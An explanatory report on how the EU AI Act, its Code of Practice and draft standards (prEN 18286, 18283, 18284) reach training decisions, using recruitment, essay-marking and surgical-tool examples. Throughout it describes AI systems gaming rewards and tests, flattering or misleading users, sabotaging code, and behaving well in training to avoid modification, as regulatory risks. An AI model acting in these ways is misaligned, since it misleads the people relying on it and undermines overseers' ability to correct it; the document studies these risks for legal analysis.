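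CEN/CLC JTC 21's draft standard, *prEN 18286* (2025), went out for comment in October 2025 and matches each of its clauses to the provisions it covers. Those provisions include the thirteen elements of Article 17(1), the basic duty to draw up technical documentation and the duty to monitor a system after release. They do not include Article 15, and the standard covers Article 17(1)(g) only if the provider also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. On that wording, the presumption gained by following the standard would support a claim that the company has proper procedures, but not that its system is accurate or its risks acceptable.

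The draft also leaves out Article 17(2), so a small firm would get no presumption that it had scaled down its procedures correctly. The committee could change such details before publication, but the draft's structure shows how the standard approaches Article 17.

Its requirements follow a sequence used in other management standards. Managers set a quality policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The provider then plans the work, develops and tests the system, monitors it in use and reviews whether the procedures work. If something fails to meet a requirement, the provider must correct it and consider whether it needs to remove the cause.

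The draft defines *quality* as compliance with regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. This is narrower than the definition in ISO 9001, which includes customers' expectations. A customer's wish for a model with a particular character, or a safety researcher's wish for one without hidden goals, would count towards quality only if it were also part of a legal requirement.

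The clauses on design and development add considerable detail to Article 17(1)(b). The provider must:

- determine the system's intended purpose;
- translate the law and the measures from its risk management into explicit requirements for the system;
- make those requirements complete, unambiguous, consistent and possible to check;
- review and approve them before release;
- verify and validate the design, fix any problems and keep records.

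Test plans must also contain limits for acceptable results, so a provider could no longer decide after a test what counted as a pass. The provider must also set out the test conditions so that others can reproduce them. But the clauses do not mention rewards, loss functions or training objectives, and the provider decides whether its requirements are detailed enough to cover them.

Many AI companies already know ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation governs AI in general, whereas EN 18286 focuses on whether each system complies with the law. CMS notes that the draft of EN 18286 adds subjects from the Act, such as serious incidents, monitoring after release and technical documentation.

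Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office considered ISO/IEC 42001 not fully aligned with the final Act. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its work, because most of the main clauses in the draft standard prEN 18286 have a counterpart there. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide a presumption of conformity with Article 17.

### Example: a tool that ranks job applicants

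Suppose a software company with 30 employees fine-tunes an open language model to rank job applicants. For each application, the model writes a short assessment and gives a score. The company trains it with reinforcement learning, using a grader trained on recruiters' past decisions. The model receives a reward when the grader predicts that a recruiter would accept the model's recommendation.

This reward is convenient because the company already has the data. The model can earn it by finding suitable applicants, but also by copying recruiters' prejudices or leaving a candidate's weaknesses out of its assessment. The table shows what the company would have to record about the reward and which degree of legal reach applies.

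| Provision | What the company would write | Degree of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, development methods | It fine-tuned an open model with reinforcement learning, using a grader trained on recruiters' decisions | Record |
| Annex IV, design choices | The system is designed to optimise for predicted acceptance by recruiters, on the assumption that they usually choose well | Record, justify |
| Article 17(1)(b) to (d) | Who approved the design, which requirements it had to meet and how the model performed in tests | Record, test |
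| Article 15 and Annex IV, accuracy | Which metrics it used, why they are appropriate and how accurate the system is for relevant groups of applicants | Test, justify |
| Article 9 | Whether the model could discriminate, how the company reduced that risk through design and why the remaining risk is acceptable | Test, justify, sometimes limit |

None of these provisions forbids the reward itself, though Article 9 comes closest. If tests show that the model ranks older applicants below equally qualified younger ones, the company must reduce that risk as far as technically feasible through design and development. It could change the reward, or keep the reward and correct the problem by changing the training data or adjusting the scores. The law limits the risk the company may leave in the product, but the company can usually choose how to meet that limit.

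Misleading assessments are a harder case. The company could argue that a flattering summary of a candidate does not threaten fundamental rights, especially since a recruiter makes the final decision. A regulator could answer that Article 14 requires systems to allow effective human oversight, and that the people responsible must be able to recognise when they rely too much on the output. Training a model to win recruiters' agreement could undermine that oversight. The regulator's argument seems stronger, but it depends on showing that the model misleads recruiters.

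The company's own tests might not show it. If the company measures accuracy by how often recruiters agree with the model, misleading assessments that persuade them will improve the result, so the metric will have the same flaw as the reward. The company would have to justify this metric in its file, and an authority could reject the justification. A better test would have independent assessors read the full applications and judge the candidates without seeing the model's recommendations. Consulting workers could also help identify problems, and CEN/CLC JTC 21 uses recruitment systems as an example of where such consultation is essential.

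Because recruitment tools go through internal control, the company could sell the product without showing this file to anyone outside. A bad reward might therefore remain in place until a complaint, incident or inspection revealed it.

### Does design control cover a model's goals?

How far Article 17 reaches depends partly on what "design control" means. The term could cover only the provider's written requirements and the system's intended purpose, or, on a broader reading, also the system's own objectives, since these are part of how it works. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so no authority has had to choose between the two readings when enforcing Article 17.

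The narrow reading fits the normal meaning of "design verification" in quality management, which is checking a design against requirements. It also fits the Act's definition of a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. In the recruitment example, if the company had no written requirement that assessments include a candidate's weaknesses, an assessment that left them out would pass design verification on this reading. Under the draft standard, the omission would also not count as a failure to meet a requirement, so the company would have no duty to look for its cause.

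Supporters of the broad reading can cite Annex IV, which requires the provider to document what the system is designed to optimise for, and AESIA's advice to verify the objective function. They can also cite the Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions "explicit or implicit objectives", and recital 12, which explains that these may differ from the intended purpose. This second argument is weaker because lawmakers knew of the difference and still tied performance and accuracy to the intended purpose.

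AESIA's advice and Annex IV also concern the objective a developer chooses, rather than the goals a model learns from it. They give good grounds for treating the reward as part of the design, but do not show that a provider must investigate every resulting tendency.

Learned goals can still come under design control through risk management. If a provider can reasonably foresee that a tendency will harm applicants' rights, Article 9 requires it to deal with the risk. Under the draft standard, the measures the provider adopts become requirements for the system, and it must verify that the design meets them. What counts as foreseeable changes as research advances. Now that researchers have published experiments on reward hacking and sycophancy, a company that rewards its model for pleasing recruiters would find it hard to argue that misleading assessments were unforeseeable.

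The two readings may therefore lead to much the same result for harm in a product's ordinary use. They differ more for tendencies that would appear only in other uses. Suppose fine-tuning changed the recruitment model so that it would sabotage software if used as a coding agent. Safety researchers would consider this a change in its goals. But the company sells the model only as a tool for ranking applicants, so neither Article 9 nor the narrow reading of design control would require the company to look for the change unless such misuse was reasonably foreseeable.

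## Does Article 10 cover the data that shape a model's behaviour?

Article 10 covers most of the data from which a model learns. However, its criteria concern errors, bias and fit with the product's purpose, and a model can learn a harmful goal from a data set that meets them. The article largely does not cover the reward that a developer applies to the data.

Article 17(1)(f), the data element of the quality management system, requires a provider to have written procedures for collecting, labelling, filtering and storing data, and for any other operation it performs on them in preparation for release. Article 10 sets the quality that these data must have. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and the Code mentions data filtering as a possible safety measure, but neither provision sets comparable quality criteria.

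Suppose a company trains a language model itself and sells it as a tool that marks pupils' essays, writes feedback and recommends what each pupil should study next. Annex III lists software that evaluates learning outcomes, so the tool is a high-risk system and Article 10 will apply to it.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 applies to three kinds of data set: training data, from which the system learns; validation data, which the provider uses to adjust the learning process; and testing data, which the provider uses to evaluate the system independently before release. Paragraph 2 requires data governance practices on eight subjects. The table lists them, based on the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*.

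| Point | Subject | What the essay company might examine |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Relevant design choices | Which essays to use, and why |
| (b) | Collection and origin of the data | Which schools supplied the essays, and whether pupils wrote them for an exam |
| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | How teachers gave the marks and how staff removed illegible scans |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data measure and represent | Whether a teacher's mark measures the quality of the writing |
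| (e) | Availability, quantity and suitability | Whether it has enough essays by younger pupils |
| (f) | Possible biases | Whether teachers gave lower marks to equally good essays by second-language speakers |
| (g) | Measures against those biases | Whether a second teacher should mark the essays without seeing names |
| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance | What to do about the lack of essays from vocational schools |

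Paragraph 3 also requires the data themselves to be relevant to the system's intended purpose and "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and omissions as possible. They must have appropriate statistical properties, for example regarding the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may meet these requirements with a combination of data sets. Under paragraph 4, the data must reflect the setting of use, so essays from American schools might not be enough for a tool sold in Portugal.

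Most of paragraph 2 requires the provider to record and justify its decisions. Paragraph 3 also limits those decisions, because the provider may not develop the system on data that do not meet the required standard. Qualifiers such as "sufficiently" still leave the provider considerable room for judgement.

Paragraph 6 sets a lighter rule for systems built without training, such as a program that awards marks according to rules its programmers wrote. Only the testing data for these systems have to meet the criteria. Paragraph 1 covers systems that involve "the training of AI models with data", while paragraph 6 covers systems that involve no training, so a robot controller that learned entirely by trial and error in a simulator might fall under neither. Large language models do not raise this problem, because they begin with pretraining on text.

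Engineers also read Article 10 as focused on data quality. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and judged that 27 directly address risks specific to AI. Eleven of the 27 are in Article 10, more than in any other article. The risk sources they derived from Article 10 include inaccurate labels, unsuitable data and harmful bias, but none concerns what a model learns to pursue. They also found that the 27 requirements do not explicitly address emergent behaviour. Four AI specialists from one institution did the sorting, so it is better evidence of how practitioners understand the Act than of how a court would.

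### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The essay company may need to know which pupils belong to ethnic minorities to check whether its tool marks them unfairly. EU data protection law generally prohibits companies from processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses this provision.

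The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and added a new Article 4a, which gives a broader permission to use sensitive data to look for bias. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. Developers of general-purpose models can therefore rely on it, although Article 4a does not oblige them to look for bias. The permission already applies, so high-risk providers can start this work before their other duties take effect.

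The conditions remain strict. A company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must then pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict access to them and keep them from other parties. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

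These conditions make the permission less useful for studying a model's other tendencies. For instance, a developer could usually use invented users to test whether its model agrees too readily with users' political opinions, so it would have difficulty showing that it needed data about real people.

### Which data count as training data?

Article 3(29) of the Act defines training data as data used for training an AI system by fitting its learnable parameters. The AI Omnibus did not change this definition, which applies at every stage of training, whether or not a person wrote the data. The table applies it to the main kinds of data that developers use to train language models. Its classifications are interpretations of the wording, since no authority has yet enforced Article 10.

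| Kind of data | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Covered | Each prediction error on the text adjusts the model's parameters |
| Example answers | Covered | Training adjusts the parameters to make similar answers more likely |
| Synthetic data from another model | Covered if the model trains on them | The definition does not depend on who or what produced the data |
| Human preference ratings | Covered if they train the model directly, otherwise arguable | They may instead train a separate reward model that is not part of the product |
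| Labels (scores) from a reward model | Arguable | They help to adjust the parameters, but may never form a stored data set |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Covered for stored instructions and problems, arguable for the surrounding software | Tools and simulators are programs, although they affect what the model learns |
| The model's outputs on those tasks | Arguable | They help to adjust the parameters, but the criteria do not suit them |

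Pretraining text clearly meets the definition, but the quality criteria fit it poorly. A large collection of web pages contains many falsehoods, and most of it has nothing to do with marking essays. The provider could reply that it cannot remove every falsehood and that its pretraining and fine-tuning data together are representative. Article 10 does not specifically require the provider to consider how the text portrays AI, even though Tice and colleagues found that this can affect a model's later choices.

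For synthetic data, the requirement on origin is the most useful. In the experiment where a misaligned model generated number sequences, the sequences could pass on its misalignment even after filtering. A provider that checked them only for errors and bias might find nothing wrong. A record of their origin would at least show which model produced them, so someone could examine that model.

Human preference ratings are harder to classify. People typically compare two answers and choose the better one. Some methods train the model directly on these choices. In others, the developer trains a *reward model* to predict what people would choose, which then scores the main model's answers during reinforcement learning. The provider could then argue that the ratings were used to fit the parameters of the reward model, which it never sells, rather than those of the high-risk system.

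A regulator would have good arguments against this. Recital 67, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Recital 67*, applies the quality criteria to data sets "including the labels", and Article 10(2)(c) mentions annotation and labelling. The ratings also determine what the main model learns. If using an intermediate model took them outside the article, providers could easily avoid scrutiny of some of their most influential data. Article 10 therefore probably covers the ratings in both cases, though its literal wording leaves room for dispute.

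The case for covering the model's own outputs is weaker. During reinforcement learning, each attempt and its score determine how the parameters change, which fits the definition of training data. But Article 10 regulates data sets, and many of its criteria assume that a provider can inspect and clean the data before using them. Requiring these attempts to be free of errors would make little sense, because the model learns by comparing failures with successes. Point (f) mentions outputs that influence later inputs, but only as a possible source of bias.

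This uncertainty matters because cheating may be visible only in a model's outputs. A model can find ways to pass the tests in a training run without solving the coding problems, even when the problems themselves are sound. If Article 10 covered only the problems, the provider could document them properly without examining what the model did with them.

The article may also cover data that a provider uses to test a model during training, even if the model never learns from them. The Act defines validation data to include data used to evaluate the trained system and tune its learning process. If the essay company used a set of test essays to decide whether to continue a run or return to an earlier checkpoint, the set would probably count as validation data and have to meet the same criteria.

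### The reward function is not a data set

A *reward function* is the rule or program that scores each output. Suppose the company has 50,000 essays with teachers' marks. It could reward the model for predicting those marks, or for writing feedback that keeps pupils using the app. The records of the essays' origin, labelling and balance could be identical, but the model would learn different tendencies.

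Paragraph 2 concerns the management of data sets, so "relevant design choices" in point (a) more naturally refers to choices about data, though a regulator might argue that it includes the reward. On the more natural reading, the reward would come under Annex IV, which requires documentation, and Article 9, which may require a change, as with the recruitment tool.

The distinction is less clear when the reward function is itself a model trained on human ratings. If Article 10 covers the ratings, the company must examine how it collected them and whether they are biased. A company that writes its reward function by hand has no such duty under Article 10, even though its program can be just as flawed. When OpenAI's model learned to skip tests, for example, the fault was in the software that checked its work. Checking the coding problems for errors and bias could have missed it.

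### Accurate data that teach flattery

Suppose the essay company wants to improve its tool's feedback. It shows pupils two comments on their essay, asks which is more helpful, and collects 200,000 choices. Pupils tend to choose the comment that praises them. After training on these choices, the model exaggerates strengths, leaves out weaknesses and recommends harder material before pupils are ready.

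The data could appear to satisfy the criteria in Article 10:

- **Relevance:** the choices concern exactly the kind of feedback the tool will give.
- **Representativeness:** the pupils match the intended users in age, region, ability and first language.
- **Errors and completeness:** each entry correctly records what a pupil chose, and none is missing.
- **Setting:** the company collected the choices during ordinary lessons.
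- **Bias:** pupils in every group prefer praise to the same extent, so the model doesn't favour one group over another.

A preference rating records only what someone preferred, so it can be accurate and still reward a false statement. The criterion on errors can keep out harmful data when the harm comes from a recognisable mistake. For example, the insecure code that made GPT-4o misaligned would probably have failed it if a provider had meant to teach good programming. But pupils who prefer praise make no mistake in recording that preference, so the criterion would not exclude their ratings.

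Point (d) may still expose the problem. The company must state what its data are supposed to measure, and it would presumably write that a pupil's choice measures how helpful the feedback is. A reviewer could then ask whether pupils know which feedback helps them. To find out, the company could ask teachers to judge a sample of the same comments without seeing the pupils' choices, or check which comments led to better essays later.

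If teachers regularly preferred the more critical comment, the pupils' choices would be a poor *proxy* (indirect measure) for helpfulness. The company would then find it hard to defend the data as suitable under point (e) or relevant under paragraph 3. It could use teachers' judgements instead, or use the pupils' choices only to assess the tone of the feedback.

This reply works only if somebody tests the assumption. Point (d) requires "the formulation of assumptions" but does not expressly require evidence for them. A company could write one sentence about helpfulness and do no more, unless an authority used the requirements on suitability and relevance to demand more. Practitioners may also read the point narrowly. Schnitzer and colleagues connect it only with insufficiently representative data, which concerns whom or what the data include. The Act's wording supports a broader reading,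 because it distinguishes what data *measure* from what they *represent*.

The company also partly controls the standard an authority would use to judge its data, because it defines the tool's intended purpose. If it sold a tool only to motivate pupils, their preferences might be a reasonable measure of success. It could not easily make that argument for a product that marks essays and decides what pupils study next.

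A regulator could also try point (f), arguing that the preference for praise is a bias and that inflated assessments damage pupils' right to education. The regulator would probably need evidence that pupils had learned less as a result.

Flattery is a relatively easy case because developers already know that people reward it. Point (d) is much less likely to help with a tendency that nobody expects. In the number-sequence experiment, a provider could state accurately what every number was and still have no reason to suspect the effect on the model.

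### The draft standards on data and bias

Two planned European standards are meant to make Article 10 more specific. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes their scope. The draft on data sets, prEN 18284, covers their design, collection and preparation, and defines ways to measure qualities such as representativeness and correctness. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias that results from an algorithm's design.

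In June 2025, the head of the working group responsible for both drafts published an outline, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025). According to the outline, the draft on data sets had separate chapters on raw data and on annotations, including annotations that an attacker has manipulated. If the final standard keeps this structure, it will strengthen the case for treating preference ratings as carefully as the answers being rated.

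The outline also called for the "semantic independence" of testing data, which presumably means that test items should not just rephrase training examples. Such a rule could help prevent misleadingly good results like Claude Sonnet 4.5's on the blackmail test. The working group was not trying to standardise the permission to use sensitive data, partly because it lacked the expertise to define terms like "strictly necessary".

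The bias standard could affect the flattery example more directly than Article 10 does. ETUC says the standard covers bias that the provider and the organisation using the system did not intend, according to their specifications. If the essay company's specification called for honest assessments, systematic flattery might count as unintended bias, whether it came from the ratings or the design of the training algorithm. The company could more easily argue that it had nothing to correct if its specification did not mention honesty.

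Neither standard is finished. The working group reviewed both drafts in January 2026 and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry in which national standards bodies comment and vote. Both were still in development in July, according to a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). DIN, Germany's standards body, now offers a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), so the public enquiry on that standard has probably begun. In August, DIN listed no published draft of the standard on data sets.

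CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that allows a draft to skip the final vote if it passes the enquiry, with the committee dealing with any comments in the next version. However, ETUC reported that the draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, failed to win enough support in its enquiry and received 1,288 comments. The European Commission must also check each standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

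EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to that citation. At the same pace, the bias standard would gain legal effect around November 2027, weeks before Article 10 begins to apply to the essay tool. The standard on data sets could well arrive later. If it does, the company would have to show without the standard's help that its data meet the criteria.

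## When do the high-risk duties bind the developer of the underlying model?

Articles 10 and 17 bind the provider of a high-risk system, which is often not the company that trained the model inside it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) notes that an AI agent and the model inside it can have different providers with different duties. Articles 10 and 17 apply to the model's developer only if it is also the provider of a high-risk system. Otherwise it is a supplier and mainly owes information to the companies that build on its model.

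Suppose a developer sells access to a large language model. A medical-software firm uses the model in a tool that estimates patients' risk of surgical complications from their records, and a hospital buys the tool to plan operations. If the tool is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it is high-risk, and Articles 10 and 17 will apply to it from August 2028. The software firm is the provider because it sells the tool under its own name. The hospital is a *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

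Suppose also that the developer rewarded the model for answers users rated highly, and that the model learned to agree with people. The tool then underestimates the risk when a surgeon's notes describe a patient as fit for surgery.

### How a company becomes the provider

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else first put on the market. Under Article 25(1), which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives in its amended form, this happens to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party if it:

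- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards; or
- changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The retailer then uses it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis. These changes would probably make the retailer the provider.

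A company can change a system's purpose without making any technical change to the system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company connects a general-purpose assistant to a recruiting tool. The tool sends the assistant CVs with a prepared prompt and receives a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it hasn't changed any of the model's parameters.

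The position is less clear when personnel staff use an ordinary assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates. If that counted as a change of purpose, many employers would become providers without intending to. Agents make the question harder, because an agent with access to a company's systems might start such work without anyone having chosen it for that purpose. Under the rules for models, however, an employer who merely gives staff access to a model already on the EU market is not the model's provider and need not verify its compliance, according to the AI Act Service Desk.

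When a new provider takes over under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system but must still cooperate with the new one under Article 25(2). The AI Omnibus spelled out that this includes, where relevant, sharing technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

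### When a general-purpose assistant is itself high-risk

Many model developers also sell an assistant, which counts as an AI system. Whether it is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat high-risk uses as part of that purpose if the developer presents the assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. This applies especially where the assistant is capable of such uses and the developer could reasonably foresee them.

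Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the developer's advertising or examples promoted it. For instance, a developer could not rely on terms that forbid use in recruitment while its website showed how the assistant ranks applicants. The developer would have to describe the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials. The law firm Paul, Weiss also applies this warning to programming interfaces for language models, although a model without further components is not an AI system under the Act.

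On this reading, a developer that failed to exclude high-risk uses would itself have to meet the duties in Articles 10 and 17. Its pretraining data, example answers and design procedures would come under the same rules as those of a company selling a purpose-built tool. This is the most direct way for the high-risk rules to reach a frontier developer's training decisions. The developer can largely control whether this happens, because it can exclude high-risk uses of its assistant and still supply the model to firms that build their own high-risk systems.

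The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation to 23 July. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it had apparently not done so by early December. Even the final version will not bind the courts. A developer could argue that the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and that failing to exclude a use is different from intending it. The Commission could answer that, under the definition, intended purpose depends on what a provider tells its customers, and that an assistant advertised for all office work is advertised for recruitment too.

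### The one-third threshold

If the software firm fine-tunes the model, it may also become the provider of a general-purpose model, with duties under Chapter V. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

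For many large language models, training computation is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Suppose the software firm starts from an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations

The threshold is one third of this, or 2.4 × 10^23 operations, so the firm would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to pass it. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of medical records would use about 4.8 × 10^18 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

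If a firm cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model required, the European Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model has systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. If a firm fine-tunes a model through the developer's programming interface, it may be unclear whether the firm or the developer made the modification. Control over the model's parameters may be an important factor in deciding this.

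The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the threshold. A firm whose modification does pass it has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate that risk.

Computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's goals. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with only 6,000 examples. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would use less than a millionth of the threshold. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but it would have difficulty arguing this about a surgical tool that agrees too readily with surgeons.

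The software firm owes the duties of Articles 10 and 17 because it sells a high-risk system. The threshold does not affect who owes them, so the firm has these duties whether it retrained the model extensively or not at all.

### What the developer must disclose

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with its suppliers. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The AI Omnibus added the words "AI model" to the list of supplies, so model developers are clearly among the suppliers. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

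The developer may have no contract with the software firm, for example if the firm gets the model through a cloud company. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts. Under this proposal, Article 25(4) would bind only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it.

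This would make the duty more practical, but Article 25(4), unlike Article 25(2), contains no such opt-out. The proposal would also suit large suppliers. The think tank CERRE published it in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft support, though CERRE states that its research is independent.

Schnurr also suggests what suppliers might share. For Article 10, this includes the general content of their data, their quality checks, known gaps and the results of bias assessments. For risk management, it includes the risks they have identified, their safeguards and the scope of their tests. The list does not specifically include rewards, training environments or problems during a training run. A supplier could also refuse requests not necessary for a particular legal duty, and recital 88 of the Act protects its trade secrets.

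The software firm can also get information without negotiating an agreement. Under Article 53(1)(b), the developer of a general-purpose model must give firms that build on it enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum content, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture, and the type, origin and curation of its training data. The developer must also record what the model is designed to optimise for, but only in its documentation for the AI Office.

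Developers of open-source models without systemic risk do not have to provide this documentation to downstream firms. The wording of Article 25(4) still covers them, but someone who downloads a model from a public website usually has nobody to negotiate an agreement with.

### What the software firm can see and change

The software firm must comply with Article 10, but it did not choose most of the data its tool learned from. On a broad reading, the firm must show that the developer's data also meet the quality criteria, because the model's parameters are part of the tool. On a narrow reading, it is responsible only for data it used itself, because it cannot correct data it has never seen. The broad reading fits the wording better, because Article 10 requires the system to be "developed on the basis of" suitable data. In practice, the firm could do little more than collect the developer's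 statements and check whether they are plausible.

The table applies this to the developer's six main training decisions, assuming the developer is not itself the provider of a high-risk system.

| Developer's decision | What the software firm can usually see | What the firm can change | Who must examine the decision under Article 10 or 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | The type, origin and curation of the data, in outline | Nothing, except by choosing another model | The firm, on the broad reading of Article 10 |
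| Specification and example answers | A published specification, but rarely the examples | It can fine-tune the model on its own examples | The firm, for the examples only and on the broad reading |
| Reward and graders | Only what the developer publishes | It can sometimes add its own reinforcement learning | Nobody, except perhaps for human ratings used as data |
| Tasks and environments | Only what the developer publishes | It can sometimes train the model on its own tasks | Nobody, except perhaps for stored instructions and problems |
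| Rewarding or penalising written reasoning | Only what the developer publishes | Nothing | Nobody |
| Continuing, rolling back or retraining | Usually nothing | Nothing, though it can sometimes keep an older version | Nobody |

The firm can still discover some of the consequences. It could give the surgical tool the same patient record with and without the surgeon's optimistic comment and compare the estimates. If the comment lowered the estimated risk, Article 9 would require the firm to reduce the danger to patients as far as technically feasible. The firm could remove such comments from the input, fine-tune the model to ignore them or switch to another model. None of this would require the developer to reconsider the reward that caused the problem.

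A tendency that doesn't show up in the firm's tests is harder to address. Suppose the same model had learned to cheat on coding tasks during training, and the developer had fixed the coding tests and continued training. The software firm would probably never learn of this. Its procedures under Article 17 cover its own work, and it would have no obvious reason to look for the effects of coding tasks in a surgical tool. The developer might still have to examine the cheating under its separate duties for models with systemic risk.

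The tool can also change after the hospital buys it, if the developer replaces the model with a newer version. According to Schnurr, whether the replacement is a substantial modification depends on whether the initial conformity assessment anticipated it. Schnurr also describes a hospital where one system's estimate of surgical risk sets the alarm threshold of another system, which monitors patients after surgery. An update to the first system could make the second less reliable, even if the second system itself is unchanged.

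### How much contracts can add

Supporters of the current division of duties can reply that the software firm may obtain by contract what the Act does not expressly give it. The firm could ask for the developer's test results on sycophancy, advance notice of new versions and the right to keep an old version until it has tested the replacement. It could also ask the developer to report failures that other customers have found. Article 25(4) strengthens the firm's position because it requires the developer, as well as the firm, to enter into a written agreement.

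The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements, which would save small firms some negotiation. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could verify sensitive information without passing it on. For example, an auditor could examine how the developer trained its model on user ratings and tell the software firm whether the developer tested the model for agreeing too readily with users.

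Contracts of this kind would help most with tendencies that both companies already know how to name and measure. A large buyer, such as a hospital group or government, might persuade a developer to change its training. A small software firm probably could not, and the developer might prefer to stop serving high-risk customers. The firm also usually negotiates after the model has been trained, so it can reject the model but not influence the reward used to train it. Whatever the contract requires, the developer cannot provide an explanation it doesn't have.

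## How must developers look for harmful tendencies in a model?

Articles 10 and 17 do not apply to a developer that supplies only a model, but the developer must still examine the model if it carries systemic risk. The Code's Safety and Security chapter sets out how. A signatory identifies the systemic risks its model could create (Commitment 2), and both tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each risk is (Commitment 3).

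When the chapter came out, CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that it went far beyond industry practice. CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The Code also requires developers to examine *propensities*, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

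### Four risks that every signatory must assess

A signatory first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which of them are systemic for its model. It must use what it knows about the model and similar models, including past incidents and near misses. Whatever the result, it must also assess four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could make attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
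- **Cyber offence:** it could enable sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by finding vulnerabilities automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** it could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to control the model itself.

The first three definitions concern what a model enables users to do, typically malicious ones. Loss of control, which the Code defines as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", does not require a malicious user. It may come from a model's tendencies, namely misalignment with human intent or values, deception, power-seeking and resistance to having its goals modified. It may also come from a model reasoning about itself, copying or improving itself, or creating and improving other AI without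 human direction. Every signatory therefore has to consider its model's goals, even if it sees no sign of a problem.

The signatory must write scenarios of how each risk could materialise. For instance, if a model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, one scenario might be that the developer's staff use it to maintain the software that grades later models, and the model weakens that software.

### The list of propensities

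Appendix 1.3.2 lists ten propensities that a signatory must consider as possible sources of systemic risk. The examples in the table do not come from the Code.

| Propensity | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Misalignment with human intent | An agent makes software tests pass without fixing the software |
| Misalignment with human values | An agent publishes private messages because this helps it finish a task |
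| Using capabilities harmfully, such as to manipulate or deceive | A model misleads a manager to get approval for an action |
| "Hallucination", misinformation or obscuring sources | A model cites a court case that does not exist |
| Discriminatory bias | A model rates equally qualified people differently by ethnic origin |
| Unreliable performance | A model gives conflicting answers to the same medical question |
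| Lawlessness | An agent breaks into a computer system to get information it needs |
| "Goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or power-seeking | A model behaves well in training so that training will not change it |
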